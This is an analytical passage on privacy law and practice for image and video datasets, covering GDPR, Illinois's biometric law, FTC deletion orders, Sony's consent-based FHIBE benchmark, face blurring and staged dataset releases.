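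Much of the statement concerns who is responsible. A wearer who shows a video only to a friend falls outside the GDPR, because the law exempts purely personal and household activity. The exemption ends if she shares the video with an unlimited audience on a public account, or films for professional reasons. A researcher who wore the glasses to collect street scenes would therefore be a controller and have all the duties above.

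The exemption doesn't cover the companies. If a wearer asks what is in front of her and the provider's AI system analyses a picture that includes other people, the provider may be a controller for those people's data. The EDPB says a company in that position should not rely on wearers' actions to meet its own duties, such as telling bystanders what happens to their data. This is a problem for any design that depends on a small light and the wearer's courtesy. The EDPB calls these reflections preliminary, and they don't ban anything.

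### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, which covers the consequences of training a model on personal data that the developer had no legal right to use. Those consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data and on who runs it.

If the model still holds personal data and the same company runs it, regulators must judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful. If a different company runs it, that company should have adequately checked how the developer got the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't make its use unlawful. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of identifying people from it, or of extracting their data by querying it, is insignificant.

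Regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. If it isn't possible to erase only that data, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if proportionate. Such an order is much stronger than a withdrawal notice, because a developer can ignore LAION's request to delete copies but risks fines if it ignores a regulator.

The opinion also leaves a gap that favours publishing first. A company could train a model on faces it had no right to use, make the model anonymous, and go on using it after paying a fine. The model would be unlikely to expose the people pictured, but they would have had no say in how it was made.

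Enforcing the law across borders is even harder. Several European regulators have imposed large fines on Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of faces from the web to sell face search to police. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintains that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

### Illinois

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on the state and the type of data. Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private company must tell a person in writing before it collects a scan of her face geometry, explain why and for how long it will keep the scan, and get her written permission. People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, and can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment,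 repeated scans of the same person count as one violation. A company that negligently scanned 10,000 people could owe $10 million. Facebook settled a case over its photo-tagging feature for $650 million.

The Illinois law comes closer than any other here to requiring real consent in advance. It covers face scans but not photographs, so a lab that publishes street pictures doesn't break it, but a company that measures the faces in them might. It also doesn't apply to government bodies, including public universities.

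Geography also limits Illinois's biometric privacy law. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon for using Diversity in Faces, IBM's dataset of faces from Flickr. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for the companies because the relevant conduct hadn't taken place mainly in Illinois. This seriously limits the law's reach over datasets that move between servers in several states.

### Orders to delete models

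The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. The case closest to computer vision involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. It had also combined millions of face images from users' photographs with faces from public datasets, and used them to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses.

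The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete former users' photographs, the faceprints it had made without users' express consent, and any models it had developed with users' photographs. Everalbum paid no fine. In 2023, the FTC imposed a similar deletion requirement on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had wrongly flagged shoppers as shoplifters, and banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

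Deleting the model avoids the difficulty of machine unlearning, but the FTC's deletion orders come years after the harm. Each order applies to one company, while a public dataset may have thousands of users. Each also depends on the company having deceived or unfairly treated consumers. Everalbum had made promises to its users but not to the strangers whose faces came from the public datasets, so a deception claim wouldn't have helped those strangers. The FTC also has no general power over non-profit organisations, including most universities.

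State laws affected what Everalbum offered. From May 2018, the company let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to turn on face recognition. Users elsewhere did not get that choice until April 2019.

### Is "publicly available" too wide?

Many US privacy laws leave out information that is already public. California's law, for example, exempts information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. Hong and colleagues, who audited CommonPool, argue that lawmakers should rethink what counts as publicly available to limit indiscriminate web scraping. They cite the personal documents and faces that CommonPool's filters missed.

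The objection to the ethics boards' exemption applies here too, because people in public photographs often didn't choose to publish them. A curator with 12.8 billion entries can't check whether they did, and it would be strange to say that a curator who hasn't checked has a reasonable belief about each entry. The objection matters more here because privacy laws also bind companies that no ethics board oversees.

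Narrowing the exception would also harm search engines, web archives and journalists, who depend on copying public material without asking. A distinction between analysing public pictures and republishing them, which would suit ethics review, would spare most of them, though web archives do both. Lawmakers would have to say how a preserved web page differs from a row in a training set, and purpose is probably the best answer available.

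### Are penalties for misuse enough?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, takes nearly the opposite view of camera glasses. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) argues that new rules aimed at the technology are premature. People had similar fears about early cameras and later about camera phones, and a phone can film all day without a warning light. Every state already has laws on recording conversations, and New York's courts ban both smart glasses and phone cameras in courtrooms. A ban on the glasses would also take away a tool that helps blind people identify objects and avoid hazards.

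Ambrose's strongest point is that a rule about glasses alone would miss the same conduct with a different device. But the laws Ambrose lists cover only part of the problem. Laws on recording conversations concern sound, and in many states one participant's agreement is enough, so they do little about silent pictures of strangers. Penalties for misuse also depend on someone complaining, but people secretly filmed by a wearer who has blocked the recording light often won't know, and people in a scraped dataset almost never do.

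Ambrose doesn't think present law is complete, either. She wants lawmakers to act against accessories that defeat the warning light, as many states do with covers that hide licence plates from toll cameras, and she supports a comprehensive federal privacy law. Her disagreement with regulators is therefore smaller than the title suggests. It is mostly about whether companies should have to prove their safeguards before selling or only answer for failures afterwards. Street View and the recording light both suggest that companies can do more before release than they do when nobody requires it.

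### Lawful and adequate

Google Street View was mostly lawful in the United States even when it showed every face. Privacy suits against Google there generally failed, though a Pittsburgh couple won one dollar for trespass because the Street View car had entered their private road. Google blurred the faces anyway. A lawyer's advice that public photographs are legal to use helps a dataset maker judge the risk of a lawsuit, but it doesn't establish whether a woman photographed at a clinic is still recognisable or would have objected.

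A lab can also leave people exposed while fully complying with the law. A European lab could write a careful impact assessment, choose the best face detector it can afford, and still miss one face in ten. It might have met its duty to the people it missed, because Article 25 requires measures that are reasonable given their cost, not measures that always work.

A protective measure can also be unlawful. If a company built a face-search tool so that people could find and remove their own pictures, Illinois law would require written permission from everyone in the collection before the company scanned their faces. The company would therefore have to find those people some other way before it could lawfully use the tool to help them. A lab that asked for permission when it took the pictures wouldn't need the tool.

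## What is the best case for waiting, and does it hold?

Researchers who release a dataset first and protect people later can argue that early curators couldn't foresee the harm, that nobody can ask millions of strangers for permission, that strict rules would leave large datasets to rich companies, and that blurring ruins pictures some research needs. Several teams have now protected their datasets before release. The best available test of these arguments is how much money those teams spent on protection and how much less useful it made their datasets.

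### Could early curators have foreseen the harm?

In 2009, a stranger who downloaded a street photograph had little chance of finding out who was in it. Almost nobody expected the cheap search tools that Prabhu and Birhane later used to identify people in ImageNet, so it seems unfair to judge a researcher for not anticipating them. Waiting might even improve the protection, because face detectors keep getting better and a lab that blurs later will miss fewer faces.

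Some of the harm did not depend on recognition software, though. A photograph taken up a woman's skirt is harmful without it, and a relative could always have recognised someone by their coat outside a clinic. Google also considered domestic violence shelters before it launched Street View in 2007, and Duke's ethics board allowed the campus video to be shared only on request.

Methods for protecting privacy were also public early on. Google published its blurring method in 2009, the same year as the first ImageNet paper. *nuScenes* (2019), a set of recordings from cars in the United States and Singapore, still used Google's main idea of accepting doubtful detections and then filtering them. It discarded any detection that didn't overlap a known pedestrian or vehicle. The team blurred 1.4 million images this way, about as many as the ImageNet challenge subset contains, because labelling faces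 by hand would have cost too much.

The prospect of better detectors is a reason to hold the pictures back until detectors are good enough, rather than publish the faces in the meantime, because recognition software also improves and works on every copy already released. Uncertainty about future harm is also a reason for caution when a lab can't recall what it publishes.

So this argument reduces the blame for early curators, at least for harms that came from later recognition software. It doesn't reduce the blame for someone who releases images of faces in 2026, because curators now know that recognition improves.

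### Can anyone ask millions of people?

The case against requiring consent for web images is strong. Even *PASS*, which introduced a dataset without people for ethical reasons, calls it "nearly impossible" to get permission from everyone in such images. A well-funded, well-meaning curator still wouldn't know whom to contact.

Some developers extend the point to any careful curation. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) discusses ALIGN, a model trained on more than a billion captioned web images. ALIGN's developers defended skipping expensive filtering by arguing that it limits the size of datasets and so holds back the models. Curators still work this way. *MONET* (2026), a large open dataset for training image generators, comes from existing web collections. Its makers collected no consent and sought no formal ethics review because the images were already public, but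 that is a better justification for viewing images than for republishing them.

But a team could ask people for consent if it recruited them. The most careful attempt at this so far is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in *Nature* in November 2025.

### FHIBE

FHIBE is a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people, built to test whether vision software works equally well for different groups. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the people come from 81 countries or regions. It also reports that the team compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets and found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. Andrews, whose recommendations on consent came out in 2023, helped create FHIBE, so the dataset is partly a trial of that advice.

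*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how the dataset was collected. Sony considered ten companies that recruit people for data collection, tried out six and hired four. An independent ethics board approved the project before collection began. Everyone pictured had to be an adult, pass a short English test and sign a consent form. The invitation told them that their pictures would be public and that somebody might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. Sony required pay of at least the local minimum wage.

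People could submit photographs they had taken as far back as 2011. So a team can use old pictures and still get consent before release, if it collects the pictures from the people in them.

The team also removed the whole bodies of bystanders, who hadn't agreed to take part, and filled the gaps with generated background. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), the team considered blurring but thought this method protected people better and kept more of the scene. The team also hid licence plates, screens, name tags and letters, and replaced exact coordinates with a city and country. Before release, it compared the images with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, a check that LAION made only after Thiel's report.

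Participants can withdraw some or all of their data for as long as the dataset is available, and Sony aims to act on each request within 30 days. It then replaces the images, publishes a new version, and emails every user to ask them to delete the old one. Sony can contact users because they must register with a name, organisation and purpose. Participants who withdraw keep their pay. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that withdrawal can't affect publications or software that others have already derived from the images, and the consent form also states this.

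FHIBE's terms forbid users to try to identify anyone, redistribute the images, or use them to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. Users may evaluate other models with the data and develop ways of finding and reducing bias, but they may not use it for other training. These terms aren't foolproof, because Sony doesn't monitor what users do after downloading the data. But FHIBE had a user list, version control and a replacement procedure from its first day, and most of the datasets that researchers later tried to recall had none of these.

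All this took more than three years. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says the team initially thought the dataset "wouldn't be that big of a deal". The recruiting companies had never handled such a complicated order, and Sony had to build its own system for checking their work. The team left out children, although including them would have made the dataset more useful. It also excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, presumably because of state privacy laws. If so, a dataset designed to respect people excluded those with some of the strongest legal protection in the United States.

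Collecting the images cost about $308,500. Quality checks, legal advice and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, and neither figure includes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The sums per image come out like this:

- Collection only: $308,500 / 10,318 ≈ $30
- With the other costs: $758,500 / 10,318 ≈ $74
- The whole ImageNet challenge subset at $30 an image: 1,431,093 × $30 ≈ $43 million
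- Only the ImageNet pictures with faces: 243,198 × $30 ≈ $7.3 million

The ImageNet subset is about 139 times the size of FHIBE. A larger project might get a lower price, and not every dataset needs people from 81 countries or regions. Still, the university lab that made ImageNet could not have afforded $43 million, and probably not $7.3 million either. According to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, Xiang described FHIBE as a small evaluation set that doesn't end the scraping of images for training.

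### Cheaper protections than consent

A team that can't afford to get consent can nearly always afford to run a face detector, which finds the faces to blur. Running a commercial detector over the ImageNet subset cost at most $1,500, or about a tenth of a cent per picture. FHIBE's $30 per picture is nearly 30,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because Sony was buying new photographs and ImageNet's team also paid workers to correct the detector's results.

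An access agreement needs a web form, and a removal channel needs an email address and somebody to answer it. Paying that person costs money for as long as the dataset is online, though much less than recruiting 1,981 people. In the AIhub interview, Xiang says of consent and pay that "there's no patching you can do on the tail end". Teams can add the cheaper measures later, but the main reason they give for skipping consent, that nobody can find the people, doesn't apply to these measures.

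*PASS* points out that when a picture was scraped from the web, someone can put the blurred version into a reverse image search and find the original. Blurring therefore protects the people in a lab's own street photographs better than those in pictures scraped from Flickr.

A curator can avoid this by choosing pictures without people, and the *PASS* team's process shows the work involved. The team started with 100 million Flickr photographs and kept the 17 million with the most permissive Creative Commons licence. Deleting damaged files and blank images left 10 million, and removing pictures in which software detected faces or bodies left 6 million. The team then took at most 80 pictures from each photographer and paid people to look through the roughly 1.5 million that remained.

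The checkers looked for people, body parts, names, licence plates and offensive content that the software had missed. They worked for three weeks, were paid 150% of the minimum wage, and flagged about 2% of the pictures, or some 30,000. A university group checked by hand a dataset as large as the ImageNet subset, which weakens the idea that people can check only small datasets.

Leaving people out of *PASS* made little difference to pretraining. The researchers pretrained networks without labels and then tested them on other tasks. On eight of 13 tests that kept the pretrained network fixed, *PASS* did better than ImageNet and the other alternatives. When they trained the networks further to locate objects in COCO, the results were within one percentage point of each other. *PASS* also matched ImageNet for pretraining networks to estimate human poses, although the later training for that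 task used pictures of people.

*PASS* can't replace ImageNet as a test of recognition, as its makers acknowledge, and a model can't learn to detect pedestrians from it alone. But researchers used ImageNet mainly for pretraining, and for that purpose a dataset without people was always an option, so they never had to choose between asking a million people for permission and exposing them.

### Consent in first-person video

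Researchers can also record new data with people's permission on a fairly large scale. Robot developers want first-person video, filmed with a head-mounted camera while people cook, clean or repair things. *HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) describes 12,500 hours of it, more than three times as much as Ego4D, an earlier collection of 3,670 hours from 931 people in nine countries. The people who filmed wore headbands with cameras, and some also wore armbands that measured muscle activity or caps that measured brain activity, so they at least knew about the recording. Lightwheel's *EgoPro* covers a further 10,000 hours. Its participants gave informed consent, and human checkers verified the automatic blurring.

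The wearer's consent doesn't cover a visitor who walks into the kitchen, so these projects still have to deal with people they record incidentally. Five recent projects did so in quite different ways. *MotorSense* (2026) pairs video of people at home with recordings of their muscle activity. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) tests whether software can answer questions about what a wearer saw earlier. *Ego-OSCAR* (2026) offers plans for a cheap head camera and recordings of housework, and *EgoTraj* (2026) follows 75 paid volunteers walking outdoors. The company Reka has released 7,834 hours of recordings of everyday life as RekaDaily-10k.

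| Dataset | What the makers did about other people in view |
| --- | --- |
| *MotorSense* | Filmed participants alone, then checked by hand that nobody else appeared |
| *SuperMemory-VQA* | Cut indoor scenes that showed the face of anyone who hadn't consented, cut conversations with outsiders, blurred passers-by outdoors and checked the blurring by hand |
| *Ego-OSCAR* | Blurred faces and screens with software; household members and visitors still appear |
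| *EgoTraj* | Blurred faces and licence plates with software |
| RekaDaily-10k, by Reka | Told paid collectors to get other adults' agreement or keep them out of the frame, and screened the videos for personal information with software |

Filming people alone is the strongest protection because it leaves nothing to blur, but it works only where the participant controls who comes in. Software on its own is much less reliable. *EgoTraj*, *MotorSense* and *SuperMemory-VQA* all used EgoBlur, a program made for first-person video, and the last two added human checks.

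Those checks matter because automatic tools can miss many faces. *CoopScenes* (2024), a driving dataset, reports that EgoBlur found only 63% of identifiable faces in its pictures, while the team's own program found 96%. The comparison favoured the team's program, which they had tuned on those pictures, while EgoBlur was built for a different kind of video. Even so, if a tool misses more than a third of the faces in any dataset, its results need a second check. *EgoEMS* (2025), which covers emergency medical work, automated that check. After EgoBlur had run, other software looked for side-on and partly hidden faces and followed each one forwards and backwards through the video.

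Reka relies more on correction after release. It deleted locations, times and device details from the files but otherwise published the videos as collected, which suggests that faces remain visible. It promises to remove anything that people report. But the licence lets anyone copy the videos and use them commercially, and the hosting site counted 256,819 downloads in one month. One person can account for many downloads, but a removal request would still come too late for most copies. *EgoTools* (2026) is more explicit about this limit. Before release, participants could ask the team to leave out their recordings, but later requests depend on the consent terms, the licence and the release procedures.

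Consent isn't always obtained, or at least documented, for first-person video either. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of video from 14,228 workers in 85 factories, and anyone who shares contact details can download it. Its description details the camera lenses but includes nothing about consent or blurring. The company may have obtained consent and blurred the footage. But workers can find it hard to refuse a camera their employer has agreed to, so a buyer or researcher would want to know how they were asked.

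Nobody can ask millions of people for permission to use pictures that are already on the web. But that doesn't explain why a team had to use those pictures, and it doesn't justify leaving faces visible.

### Would strict rules leave large datasets to rich companies?

In 2021 OpenAI had a collection of 400 million captioned images that outsiders could not examine. LAION made its first large dataset, LAION-400M, as an open counterpart. If universities and volunteers had to follow rules that companies ignored, those companies would still train models on the same strangers' faces, and the public would know less about those models.

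Open release did help critics. Birhane and colleagues downloaded the full list of 413,871,335 links and captions and searched it for ordinary words. The word "Latina" appeared in 37,769 captions, and 28% of those entries contained a term such as "porn" in the caption or web address. For "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, the share was 34%. The search was crude because its terms also included "hot" and "adult". But LAION's own filter had rated 79% of the flagged "Desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues could show that the filter was unreliable only because they had the data, and Hong and colleagues needed similar access to audit CommonPool.

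Auditors don't need anonymous downloads for this, however. They could have registered, signed an agreement and run the same searches. Publishing LAION-400M also exposed more people, in addition to those in OpenAI's private collection, and gave outsiders only indirect evidence of what that collection might contain.

Whether strict rules favour rich organisations depends on the rules. A consent requirement probably would, at least for big datasets. Sony spent three years and more than $750,000 on the 10,318 images in its FHIBE dataset, which a doctoral student couldn't do. Small groups could share the work, as Andrews and colleagues suggest, or use datasets that richer organisations publish, such as FHIBE, which is free to universities and companies.

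Blurring is different, as *AViD Dataset* (Piergiovanni and Ryoo, 2020) shows. The paper describes 450,000 video clips of 887 kinds of action, which the researchers found by searching in 22 languages. They blurred the faces before releasing the clips for anyone to download. Earlier datasets of this kind were lists of YouTube links, and over 10% of the videos in one popular set disappeared within a few years, so researchers could no longer compare results fairly. AViD's clips had Creative Commons licences, so Piergiovanni and Ryoo could alter and share them.

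AViD was thus both more open and better protected than its rivals. It had drawbacks for the people filmed, who can't remove a clip from AViD by deleting it from Instagram, and the licence came from whoever uploaded the clip. But everyone who got the dataset received a copy with the faces blurred.

The worry about rich companies is a good reason to apply rules to companies as well, and to keep any consent requirement within what a small lab can manage, but it doesn't justify a small lab skipping face blurring.

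### Does protection spoil the data?

Some research requires visible faces. A security camera company can't build a good face detector from blurred faces, and nobody can test whether software works equally well on dark and light skin if grey boxes cover the skin. Curators of such datasets would say that early protection makes the data useless, and that it makes sense to add protection only once the research is finished.

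For most tasks, blurring reduces accuracy only slightly. Piergiovanni and Ryoo trained the same network on AViD with and without blurring, and blurring lowered its accuracy from 48.2% to 47.9%. Pretraining on the blurred version instead of the unblurred one lowered scores on two other video datasets by 0.2 and 0.4 points. These results fit the small losses from blurring ImageNet. However, they understate the loss a little, because Piergiovanni and Ryoo had already dropped actions that depend on the face, such as smiling and putting on eyeliner, which makes AViD useless for studying smiles.

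Driving datasets are a harder test, since self-driving cars have to detect people. In nuScenes, where faces are blurred throughout, one program that used only camera images did better on pedestrians than on six of the nine other kinds of object. This is expected, since a pedestrian in a street scene is mostly clothing and legs. The result doesn't measure how much blurring reduced accuracy, because the program was never trained or tested on the unblurred images.

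Teams can also label the pictures first and blur them before release. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic-camera images, had volunteers mark the vehicles in unblurred pictures so that they could recognise small ones accurately. The team then blurred faces and licence plates in the published version, but the volunteers had already seen the faces.

*UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), another driving dataset, has 163,200 images, and the team marked and blurred all visible faces and plates in them. The team also published the positions of the blurred areas and the size of the blur, so that others can replace the faces with generated ones. The same information could also help someone reverse the blur. Piergiovanni and Ryoo varied the settings at random for that reason.

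Blurring does defeat the purpose of some research, such as fairness tests of face software. The FHIBE dataset shows people's faces with their consent. *FHIBE*, an article by a team member on a Springer Nature site, reports that models tended to do better on younger people and those with lighter skin, though this varied. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, misjudged people's gender because of their hairstyles. Another model, BLIP-2, disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with rural places and with crime. A test like this needs thousands of pictures, not millions, so the researchers with the best reason to refuse blurring can afford to get consent.

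Training a face recognition system is the hardest case, because developers usually want far more faces than anyone has recruited with consent. Synthetic faces might help. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that software trained on generated faces can recognise real people reliably. Generated sets often exceed a million images, and developers know which pictures show the same person.

But the generators have to learn from real faces. Most trained on collections such as CASIA-WebFace, which holds 494,414 pictures of 10,575 people, taken from the film website IMDb without consent. The study treats FFHQ as a step forward because the photographers chose open licences, but the people photographed didn't give permission by that choice. One dataset, DigiFace-1M, started from face scans that people had explicitly agreed to. Until that is normal, synthetic faces will reduce how often strangers' pictures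 circulate, but those people still won't have a say in how their pictures are used.

Privacy protection spoils data for a minority of tasks, and for those a team should either look for consenting people or limit access to the data. The argument for waiting fails for object recognition, most video research and probably most driving research, which make up much of the field.

### Could a lab release in stages?

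A lab that wants to start early could give a small, reviewed part of the data to a few registered groups, fix the problems they find, and then release the data more widely. Protections added along the way would reach the first groups late, but the lab knows who they are and can ask each of them to replace its files.

A small first stage is surprisingly good at finding common faults, because what matters is the size of the sample and not the size of the dataset. About 0.854% of the CommonPool pictures that Hong and colleagues examined had a face the software had missed. If someone had carefully checked 1,000 random pictures before release, the chance of finding none would have been:

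(1 − 0.00854)^1,000 ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,300

One person could have looked through 1,000 pictures in an afternoon. On average, she would have found eight or nine missed faces, enough to show that a dataset of 12.8 billion pictures had a very large problem.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. LAION removed 2,236 links to known illegal images from a list of 5.85 billion, or one in 2.6 million. A sample of 1,000 would have had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of including any. Finding such faults requires automatically checking every entry, as Sony did with FHIBE.

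Some teams already release data in stages. Sony first released FHIBE inside the company, where several teams used it to check their models for bias before outsiders could get it. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a set of laser scans of streets in India, began with the scans and their labels. The team plans to add panoramic photographs after blurring faces and licence plates. A face appears in the scans as only about nine points, and the team still deleted the colour from all points on people. Users get different levels of access, but no level includes unblurred photographs, so other researchers can start work on the scans now without reducing the privacy of the people photographed.

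RekaDaily-10k is also being released in batches, but each batch is public immediately under a permissive licence. This lets Reka publish sooner, but gives it no chance to correct a mistake while few people have the files.

A proper staged release would keep most of the benefits of starting early. The lab can publish its paper, claim to be first, and learn from users who notice bad labels as well as missed faces. The main drawback is that researchers outside the first group, who may have the fewest connections, would wait longer for access. Publishing the access criteria and a date for the next stage would help, and so would quick decisions. Lightwheel says it reviews requests within two to three business days. Conferences would have to accept the arrangement, though, and NeurIPS currently treats gated access as an exception.

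Releasing a dataset in stages doesn't mean the people in it have consented. With its own photographs, a lab can at least let people refuse, if it tells them about the project during the first stage and removes anyone who objects before the second. For scraped pictures, staging gives the people shown no more say than before, and the lab would have to decide before the last stage whether it can defend publishing them at all.
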